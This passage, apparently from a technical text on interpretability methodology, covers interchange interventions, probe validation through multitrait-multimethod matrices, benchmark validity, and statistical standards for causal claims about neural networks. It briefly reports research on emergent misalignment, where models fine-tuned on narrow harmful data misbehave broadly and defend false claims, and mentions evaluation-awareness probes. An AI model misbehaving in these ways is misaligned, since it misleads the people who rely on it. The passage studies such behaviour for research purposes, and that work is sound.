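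Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test to the third entry of the toy network, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. The part of $(0,0,1)$ that can affect the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Using this part in the patching formula gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction fails a test it should pass.

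Their calculation depends on how the vector is scaled. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length one. When we rescale $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ to length one, the patch gives 5, the full effect, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the discrepancy worse. But the misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled, because any patch along the output weights copies the other run's output. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the faithful one only 20%. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in the toy network, and the case for an illusion depends on the GPT-2 results.

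Wu and colleagues don't find those results convincing. The MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. By comparison, the model itself gets 91.6% right, and their own work on another model reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of objection in their paper, arguing that several components contribute to the answer, so one that removes almost half the preference is important even if it rarely switches the answer alone.

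Wu and colleagues' broader objection is that a disconnected part is not enough to make a direction misleading. Activations can vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part too. The comparison with the whole MLP layer is stronger evidence, but it has two possible explanations. The layer may play no role in choosing the name, or it may contain two signals that cancel. In the toy network, for example, patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ raises the output by 4, patching along $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ lowers it by 4, and patching both leaves it at 1.

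Makelov and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely, partly because they also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. The MLP direction is evidence that a researcher can steer the model through this layer, but it is poor evidence that the model normally sends the order of the names through it, since replacing everything in the layer did not move the answer towards the wrong name.

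The same distinction matters for claims about where a model stores facts. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed a landmark's recalled location, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of those directions. They also showed that ROME, which edits facts by making a small change to an MLP's weights, is approximately equivalent to intervening along one direction in layers 20 to 35. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that does not store the fact.

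### Alignment maps without restrictions

Distributed alignment search looks for a linear match between activations and the variables of a proposed algorithm. The rule that matches them, called an alignment map, does not have to be linear in general, but the test becomes too easy to pass if the map is unrestricted.

A researcher might propose two algorithms for a network that outputs the XOR of two bits, $u \oplus v$, and has a different activation for each of the four inputs. The first algorithm stores $z = u$ and then combines it with $v$. The second computes $z = u \oplus v$ and outputs it. An unrestricted map can label each activation $(u, v)$ for the first algorithm and $(u \oplus v, u)$ for the second. To test either algorithm, the researcher changes the first value in the pair and substitutes the activation labeled with the new pair.

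Both algorithms pass every such test. Under the second set of labels, for example, input 00 has the label $(0,0)$. Changing $z$ to 1 gives $(1,0)$, the label for input 01, and the network outputs 1, as predicted. The test would succeed even if the network had memorised the four answers.

Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that unrestricted maps can fit an algorithm even to networks with random weights. Restricting the map makes the test harder to pass. If a layer stores $u$ and $v$ in separate entries, a linear map can produce the first set of labels but not the second. However, the researcher then has to defend the assumption that the network stores its variables linearly.

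### Replacing the whole activation

Researchers can avoid learned directions by replacing the entire activation at a chosen layer and token with one the network produced on a real prompt. This method uses no probe or alignment map, so probe errors and an overfitted map can't affect the intervention. However, the inserted activation may not fit naturally with the rest of the run.

Jiang used this method on the pretrained Mamba, replacing the activation at one token after the second-to-last layer. The patch closed 97.5% of the gap in the answer's score between the two runs on parity and 98.4% on brackets. Ablating one direction had barely affected the model this late in the network. The patch shows that the activation holds almost everything the model needs for its answer at that token, which the ablation could not show.

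Patching a whole activation is less precise, because the activation contains everything that differs between the two prompts. The result can't be attributed to one property unless the prompts differ only in that property. Late in a network, the activation may also contain the finished answer, and the patch would then work regardless of which intermediate values the network had used. The Mamba result has this limitation because only one layer was left to run. Merin's pairs of arithmetic problems avoid it because both problems in a pair have the same answer.

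A null result can also mislead, because replacing a whole layer cannot separate two signals that cancel, and Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that other components can compensate for a change. Smaller patches can have larger effects than replacing the whole activation. In GPT-2, patching the learned direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for patching the whole residual stream. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of this difference, so the learned direction may have slightly exaggerated the natural effect.

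Given these strengths and weaknesses, it seems sensible to patch the whole activation first and look for a smaller part only if the output changes. Merin did this with the capital-city prompts before trying the clamp.

### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

Every intervention in this section supports a causal conclusion only under certain assumptions, called identification assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers should state them, as economists do when they claim that a policy caused an outcome. For example, a large patching effect shows that the output changed, but attributing the change to a particular pathway requires assuming that the patch did not activate another one.

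They propose that papers do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons for believing them.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, an analysis of how the result changes if it fails, or a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions were false.

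Some of the checks above would meet the fourth requirement. Researchers who ablate a property assume they have removed all of it, and refitting a probe can show that they haven't. Those who patch along a direction assume that no dormant pathway produced the effect, which they can check by comparing the result with patching the whole layer. For a learned alignment, researchers can repeat the search on a network with random weights. None of these checks proves the assumption, but each could have exposed a mistake in a kind of result that has been published.

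Some evidence suggests that researchers neglect these assumptions. Lin and Liu examined ten deliberately chosen papers, which one person coded. None had a section dedicated to the assumptions, though six discussed them in part. An audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its two coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which are unlikely to include a numbered list of assumptions. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

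Lin and Liu accept that compulsory sections could turn into boilerplate. They want reviewers to distinguish a routine checklist from assumptions stated with a result that would refute them. They would also exempt papers that make no causal claim, so a researcher who reports only that a probe can read a property would not have to defend an account of how the network uses it.

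## When is agreement between methods evidence?

Two probes can agree because both detect the same property or make the same mistake. Psychologists call agreement that comes from a shared method common-method variance. For example, people who score high on a depression questionnaire may also score high on an anxiety questionnaire partly because of how they answer questionnaires. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods are unlikely to make the same mistakes, and researchers can design studies to check whether they do.

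### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring at least two properties, or traits, by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Measurements of the same property by different methods should correlate strongly (convergent validity). They should also correlate more strongly than measurements of different properties, even those made by the same method (discriminant validity).

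Suppose a researcher has a probe for whether a statement is true. Familiar phrases are often true, so the probe may be responding to familiar wording instead. The researcher scores 500 statements for both truth and familiarity with each of three methods: a linear probe, a sparse-autoencoder direction, and a language model that answers questions about activations (the "reader"). Each statement therefore has six scores.

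Suppose a share $v$ of each score's variance comes from the intended property and a share $g$ comes from an error common to all three methods. A share $m$ comes from an error specific to one method, which affects both its truth score and its familiarity score. The rest is noise. If truth and familiarity have a correlation of $\phi$ among the statements, and the other parts are independent, the expected correlations are:

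| Pair of scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same property, different methods | $v + g$ |
| Different properties, same method | $\phi v + g + m$ |
| Different properties, different methods | $\phi v + g$ |

If the methods work well, we might have $v = 0.70$, $g = 0$, $m = 0.20$ and $\phi = 0.2$. With these values, the matrix passes. The bracketed diagonal entries show how well each score agrees with a repeat of itself.

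| | Truth: probe | Truth: autoencoder | Truth: reader | Familiarity: probe | Familiarity: autoencoder | Familiarity: reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: probe | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Truth: autoencoder | 0.70 | (0.90) | | | | |
| Truth: reader | 0.70 | 0.70 | (0.90) | | | |
| Familiarity: probe | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.14 | (0.90) | | |
| Familiarity: autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.70 | (0.90) | |
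| Familiarity: reader | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.70 | (0.90) |

Now suppose the researcher developed all three methods on data in which long statements were more often false and unfamiliar. The scores mostly track length, which has nothing to do with truth or familiarity in the 500 test statements. With $v = 0.10$, $g = 0.60$ and the other values unchanged, the matrix fails:

| | Truth: probe | Truth: autoencoder | Truth: reader | Familiarity: probe | Familiarity: autoencoder | Familiarity: reader |
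|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: probe | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Truth: autoencoder | 0.70 | (0.90) | | | | |
| Truth: reader | 0.70 | 0.70 | (0.90) | | | |
| Familiarity: probe | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.62 | (0.90) | | |
| Familiarity: autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.70 | (0.90) | |
| Familiarity: reader | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.70 | (0.90) |

The three truth scores agree as well as before, so a researcher who measured only truth could not tell the two cases apart. The problem is visible in the familiarity scores, because the probe's truth score correlates more strongly with its own familiarity score (0.82) than with the other two truth scores (0.70).

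However, a failed matrix doesn't prove that the methods are at fault, because the properties themselves may be closely related. If the methods work well but $\phi = 0.9$, the three kinds of correlation are 0.70, 0.83 and 0.63, almost the same as when the scores track length. The researcher can separate these explanations by testing equal numbers of familiar truths, familiar falsehoods, unfamiliar truths and unfamiliar falsehoods, which makes $\phi$ zero. The correlation between different properties measured by different methods then falls to 0 if the methods work, but only to 0.60 if they track length.

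### Filling in the matrix for real probes

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an online assessment of probing, includes a multitrait-multimethod matrix for standard linear probes in which every cell is empty. The *Case Study* attributes this to researchers usually applying one method to one concept at a time, and proposes comparing the probe with an intervention or an analysis of the network's weights. These comparisons would be useful, although, as explained earlier, a probe and an intervention can disagree without either being wrong.

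Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) provide enough data in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* to fill in a few cells. They asked whether a language model that plays a historical figure also comes to represent that person's false beliefs as true. One measure was the score from a truth probe. For the other, a behavioural measure, they made the model assert a claim, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it defended the claim.

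In models fine-tuned to play a character, the correlation between a statement's probe score and whether the model defended it averaged 0.21. The model defended about 7% of statements one standard deviation below the average probe score and 27% of those one standard deviation above. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the two methods validate each other, but acknowledge that the relationship is not strong. A yes-or-no outcome limits the maximum correlation, but 0.21 is still weak evidence that the two methods measure the same thing. Some of the correlation may come from plausible statements being easier to defend. It fell to 0.15 when the researchers used the change in probe score instead of the score itself.

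They also tested discriminant validity by training a second probe to separate false statements the historical figure would have believed, such as that an "aether" carries light, from false statements the figure would have rejected. This probe was 95.2% accurate, but its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's (cosine similarity −0.003). The average truth scores are more informative, because perpendicular directions can still produce correlated scores if the activations vary along both together. The averages were −1.10 for the false beliefs, −0.97 for the other falsehoods and +0.41 for true statements the figure would have accepted. The truth probe therefore wasn't just measuring what the figure would say. The researchers accept that it might still track how coherent or likely a statement is, which is similar to the familiarity problem in the invented example.

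The behavioural measure had weaker discriminant validity. Models trained on harmful data defended false claims at high rates on every topic, including ordinary facts, for which the truth probe showed little or no change. Sturgeon and colleagues interpret this as a general tendency of the models to stand by whatever they have said.

### How shared errors shrink the evidence

Researchers sometimes report that many probes gave the same result, as if each were a separate witness. How much the extra probes add depends on how their errors are related. Suppose $k$ methods estimate the same quantity, each with error variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $r$. The error variance of their average is

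$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)r\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

So the $k$ methods count as $k_{\text{eff}}$ independent ones. Ten probes with $r = 0.9$ count as

$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.9} \approx 1.1$$

Adding more probes of the same kind would hardly help, because $k_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/r$, which is 1.11 here. With $r = 0.5$, ten methods count as 1.8, the same as two methods with $r = 0.1$.

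The $r$ in this formula is the correlation between errors, not between scores. Two accurate probes will have highly correlated scores because both are right. To estimate $r$, a researcher needs cases with known answers, such as planted properties, and has to assume that the errors are about as strongly correlated on the real network.

The way researchers build probes often indicates whether the probes could share an error. Of the ten evaluation-awareness probes described earlier, one was built from sixteen pairs of prompts and another from four of the same pairs, so any peculiarity of those four pairs would affect both probes. Changing a probe's random seed rules out even fewer shared errors, because the data, the labels and the type of probe stay the same.

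### Benchmarks that agree because of their format

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's ideas to 56 AI benchmarks. The study covers model outputs, not activations, but researchers who compare probes could copy much of its design.

They ran 53 models on the benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the best models from the median and four with formatting problems. For every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they correlated the models' rankings.

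Benchmarks for the same capability usually ranked models similarly, but benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed just as well. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Discriminant validity was clearer for refusal and over-refusal (rejecting harmless requests), because models that scored well on one tended to score badly on the other, as the designers of over-refusal benchmarks had expected.

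To look for common-method variance, Desai and colleagues tested whether a shared concept or a shared format better predicted the correlation between two of the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. When they divided the benchmarks into three formats (multiple-choice questions, free answers that must match a label, and free answers graded by another language model), the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they distinguished only between grading by a language model and everything else, the coefficient was 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

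Benchmarks for bias showed the same problem in a form closer to the original matrix. Scores for gender bias and racial bias on one benchmark correlated more strongly than scores for gender bias on two different benchmarks. A researcher who used only that one benchmark might have concluded that models with more gender bias also have more racial bias.

Desai and colleagues also devised a relabelling test for a single benchmark $b$:

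$$\text{relabelling statistic} = \overline{|\rho|}(b, \text{proposed concept}) - \overline{|\rho|}(b, \text{current concept})$$

Each term is the average absolute correlation between $b$ and the other benchmarks for that concept. For the accuracy score of BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, the statistic was 0.15 in favour of reasoning (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, so a model can fail through bias or through poor reasoning. A researcher could use the same test to check whether a supposed truth probe agrees better with measures of familiarity than with other measures of truth.

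Two features of the study limit its conclusions. Benchmark papers often describe their concepts vaguely, so Desai and colleagues had to assign the concepts themselves. Weak agreement may therefore mean that two benchmarks measure different things that share a name. The study also did not control for general ability, which may make a strong model do well on almost everything. This could explain the high correlations between capabilities even if every benchmark is valid. Probe scores may have a similar general factor, such as how confidently the network processes a sentence.

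The uncertainty calculations are also worth copying. Models from one developer often resemble each other, so the researchers resampled whole model families instead of individual models. A probing study could similarly resample whole templates or topics, because a thousand statements made from ten templates provide much less independent evidence than a thousand unrelated statements.

### Voting among neuron-ranking methods

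When nobody knows the right answer, researchers may use agreement between methods as a substitute. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023), Fan, Dalvi and colleagues did this for six methods that rank neurons by their relevance to a concept, such as a part of speech. They reasoned that neurons chosen by several methods were more likely to be informative.

Three methods ranked neurons by their weights in a linear probe trained with an L1 penalty (Lasso), an L2 penalty (Ridge) or both (LCA). A fourth fitted Gaussian distributions. A fifth, IoU, measured how often a neuron's high activations coincided with the concept. The sixth, Probeless, used the difference between a neuron's average activation on words with the concept and on other words. The researchers took each method's top 10, 30 and 50 of the 768 neurons in a layer and calculated their average overlap with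 the other methods' selections. They also scored each method against a combined ranking of the others.

The table shows results for parts of speech in BERT, with overlap and agreement averaged over layers 1, 6 and 12. The last column shows the accuracy, averaged over all layers, of a separate linear classifier that uses only a method's top 50 neurons. The researchers reported this accuracy for four of the methods and for random neurons.

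| Method | Average overlap | Agreement with combined ranking | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 | 0.94 |
| LCA | 0.258 | 0.514 | not reported |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 | 0.95 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 | 0.93 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 | 0.97 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 | not reported |
| Random neurons | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.86 |

Ridge ranks first of six methods by classifier accuracy but fifth by agreement with the combined ranking. Fan and colleagues distrust the accuracy test because it favours methods that resemble the classifier, and because even random neurons do well on it. But the combined ranking has a similar bias, since it favours methods that resemble each other. The paper's claim that the methods share over 60% of their top neurons fits only two of the pairs it discusses, Probeless with LCA (66%) and Lasso with LCA (up to 64%). Lasso and LCA both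 use an L1 penalty, so their agreement is unsurprising. Ridge shared at most 29% of its top neurons with any other method.

Agreement between Probeless and the L1 methods looks more impressive because Probeless fits no classifier, but both could make the same error of favouring neurons with large activations if the researcher does not rescale the neurons first. Such a neuron tends to have a large difference in averages, which raises its Probeless ranking. A probe can also use it with a small weight, which keeps the L1 penalty low.

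A small calculation shows how similar methods can win a vote. Suppose three near-copies of one method overlap with each other by 0.9, and every other overlap among five methods is 0.2. Each copy has an average overlap of

$$\frac{0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2}{4} = 0.55$$

The other two methods average 0.2, even if one of them is exactly right. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that such a "lobby" can skew the result and recommend using diverse methods and inspecting each pair. This helps, but methods that look different can still share training data, labels or a bias toward large activations. Eger and colleagues gave the same warning about their "region of stability" for sentence encoders.

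### Several explanations that all fit

Methods can also agree on one explanation when others fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues reported in 2025 that many incompatible explanations could account for one small network. This is the problem of non-identifiability described earlier, and a network that computes the XOR of two bits shows why agreement doesn't resolve it. Let its four hidden units compute

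$$h_1 = u \lor v, \quad h_2 = u \land v, \quad h_3 = u \land \lnot v, \quad h_4 = v \land \lnot u$$

and let it output 1 whenever

$$0.55(h_1 - h_2) + 0.45(h_3 + h_4) > 0.25$$

Both brackets equal the XOR. Setting $h_3$ and $h_4$ to zero leaves a sum of 0.55 or 0, and the network still answers correctly. Setting $h_1$ and $h_2$ to zero instead leaves a sum of 0.45 or 0, and the answers are still correct. The two circuits share no units and describe different algorithms: "at least one bit but not both", and "the first bit alone or the second bit alone".

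Two search methods that prefer large weights would both return $h_1$ and $h_2$. The network uses all four units, so their perfect agreement would come from the shared preference. Intervening on a unit outside the proposed circuit shows that the circuit is incomplete. When both bits are 0, setting $h_3$ to 1 raises the sum to 0.45 and changes the output, which could not happen if only $h_1$ and $h_2$ mattered.

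### What to hold fixed in a comparison

Estimators can be compared fairly only once it is clear what each one estimates, including over which population of inputs and interventions. In the single-author preprint *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) compressed a layer of an image classifier, swapped some of its internal values between images, and measured how often the compressed and original networks still agreed. One compressed version agreed 98.4% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 55.9% when the chance was 50%. Both figures can be right, because they describe different populations of interventions.

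The estimators should then receive the same activations, labels and train-test split. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, note that the two set-ups in a comparison usually differ in either the network that produces the activations or the probe, but not both. If both change, the researcher can't tell which one caused a difference in the results.

Each estimator also needs the same tuning budget. Suppose 50 settings of a probe are equally good, but chance makes their validation scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 50 will score about 0.022 higher than a typical one. Scoring the chosen setting on fresh data removes this bias but not the real advantage of a well-tuned probe over an untuned one, so the budgets should match.

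Choosing a layer is a form of tuning too. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 models for properties such as a word's last letter. They divided the words into three groups and chose the layer for each group using only the other two. Choosing the layer that scored best on the test words would have raised the reported accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019. This bias is small, but it could change which of two estimators looks better when they differ by 0.01.

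Using one fixed layer for every estimator isn't necessarily fairer. The truth probe that Sturgeon and colleagues trained on plain text had an AUROC of 0.92 on chat-formatted text at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, but fell to chance at layers 24 to 30. It is better to choose each estimator's layer by the same held-out rule and to report the scores at all layers.

### Crossing probes with models

A comparison on one network can't show whether a difference between estimators holds for other networks. To find out, researchers can apply every estimator to every model, ideally with several datasets and random seeds, and measure how much of the variance in the results comes from each of these factors. Méloux and colleagues have also analysed the variance of circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour.

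The most important part of this variance is often the interaction between probe and model. If one probe reads 0.4 higher than another on every model, both still rank the models in the same order. The rankings may differ if the gap changes from model to model.

Sturgeon and colleagues used the smallest version of this design. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama for each of 30 characters and trained a new truth probe on each copy. They applied both the original and new probes to both the original and fine-tuned models. The table gives the average scores over 14,400 statements and the 30 characters.

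| | Original probe | New probe | Effect of changing the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.891 | −1.317 | −0.426 |
| Fine-tuned model | −1.242 | −1.606 | −0.364 |
| Effect of changing the model | −0.351 | −0.289 | |

On average, changing the probe lowered the score by 0.395 and changing the model lowered it by 0.320. The choice of probe accounts for about 60% of the variance among the four averages, the model for about 40%, and the interaction for less than half a percent. An absolute score is therefore not very informative by itself, but both probes support the conclusion that fine-tuning lowered the scores. The probes gave different scores even though their directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.97, so similar directions don't guarantee similar scores.

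This design measured how stable the scores were at layer 30, one of the layers where the probe failed to transfer. If the statements were in chat format, the scores may therefore have had little to do with truth.

The interaction was larger in another of their experiments, on emergent misalignment, where training a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes it misbehave more broadly. They measured how far false statements denying historical atrocities moved towards "true" on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1.

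| Model | New probe for the misaligned model | Original probe throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.29 | 0.48 |

Every number is positive, so the finding that these statements moved towards "true" doesn't depend on the probe. But the probe does affect how the models compare. Qwen 3 moved least when measured with the new probes, but almost as much as Qwen 2.5 when measured with the original ones. About 70% of the variance in the table comes from the choice of probe, 16% from the model and 14% from the interaction. With one number per cell, we can't separate the interaction from noise. Repeating the experiment with different seeds and sets of statements would make that possible.

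Calibration can matter as much as the probe's direction. In Llama models given more intensive character training, Sturgeon and colleagues measured how much more the character's false beliefs moved towards "true" than other falsehoods did. The difference was 0.04 with the original probe. It rose to 0.39 when they kept that probe's direction but recalculated the two ends of the scale on the trained model. With new probes, it was 0.20. All three estimates are positive, but the largest is about ten times the smallest.

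### Deciding in advance what counts

Researchers who choose a threshold after seeing the results can nearly always find one that supports their conclusion, so they should decide beforehand how large a difference matters and allow three verdicts. A claim that a score is at least 0.90 passes if the whole confidence interval is above 0.90, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is unresolved otherwise.

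When two probes classify the same examples, the comparison should use that pairing. McNemar's test, which Zhu and colleagues use, counts only the examples on which exactly one probe is right. If probe A alone is right on 60 of 1,000 examples and probe B alone on 40, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(60-40)^2}{60+40} = 4.0$$

This is just above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. If the counts are 160 and 140, the accuracies still differ by two points, but the statistic is only 1.3.

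Zhu and colleagues also propose a way to estimate from a pilot study how much data a comparison needs. In their case studies, the recommended amount always gave more than an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the theory behind the recommendation is doubtful. For a probe with 4,097 weights that can each take $2^{32}$ values, they count $2^{32} \times 4{,}097$ possible probes, when the number is $(2^{32})^{4097}$. With the correct count, their limit on the error in accuracy at 65,536 examples rises from 0.039 to about 1.7, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. The method is therefore a rule of thumb supported by simulations.

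Testing several properties or estimators requires a further correction, because one of them may pass by luck. Acharya and colleagues set their criteria in advance and used Holm's method when a claim covered four tasks. This method multiplies the smallest p-value by four, the next by three, and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. Their finding that a question's effect on probe accuracy grows with model size still held after this correction, with adjusted p-values of at most 0.018. Because their 16 models came from only seven families, they also computed intervals by resampling whole families.

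Another problem arises when researchers check the results as they come in and stop once they look good. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one sample size chosen in advance, and each extra look gives chance another opportunity. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks. For scores between 0 and 1, a simple version has a half-width after $n$ tests of

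$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

The $\delta_n$ add up to the allowed error rate $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.05, the total risk of error is at most 5%, even if the researcher checks the results after every test. This makes the interval wider. After 2,000 tests, its half-width is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the corresponding interval with a fixed sample size.

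A "betting" version of the interval is often narrower. Each possible value of the average is assigned an imaginary gambler, who starts with $1 and bets against that value. If the value is right, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The interval excludes every value whose gambler has reached $20.

Asiaee applied both versions to circuits for the names task in GPT-2 Small. The score was the share of the model's normal preference for the right name that returned when Asiaee restored a circuit's activations in a corrupted prompt. For a circuit of three attention heads, the estimated score after 2,000 tests was 0.964. The simple interval extended below 0.90, so it could not confirm the claim that the score was at least 0.90. The betting interval, with a half-width of about 0.005, confirmed the claim and had already done so after 110 tests. Because the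 choice of interval can change the verdict, researchers also have to make it before they see the results.

Asiaee's procedure returns "not certified" for any claim that does not pass within the budget, whether the claim failed or was left unresolved. In the image classifier with a 50% chance of swapping, the best compressed network scored 0.689, with a half-width of 0.046. This is clearly below 0.90, so more data would not get the claim certified, but more data might have settled the simple interval for the three-head circuit.

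A narrow interval shows only that sampling error is small. Asiaee acknowledges that it can't show whether an explanation captures the network's causal structure. In the XOR network, both two-unit circuits reproduce every answer, so both would pass a behavioural test however narrow the interval.
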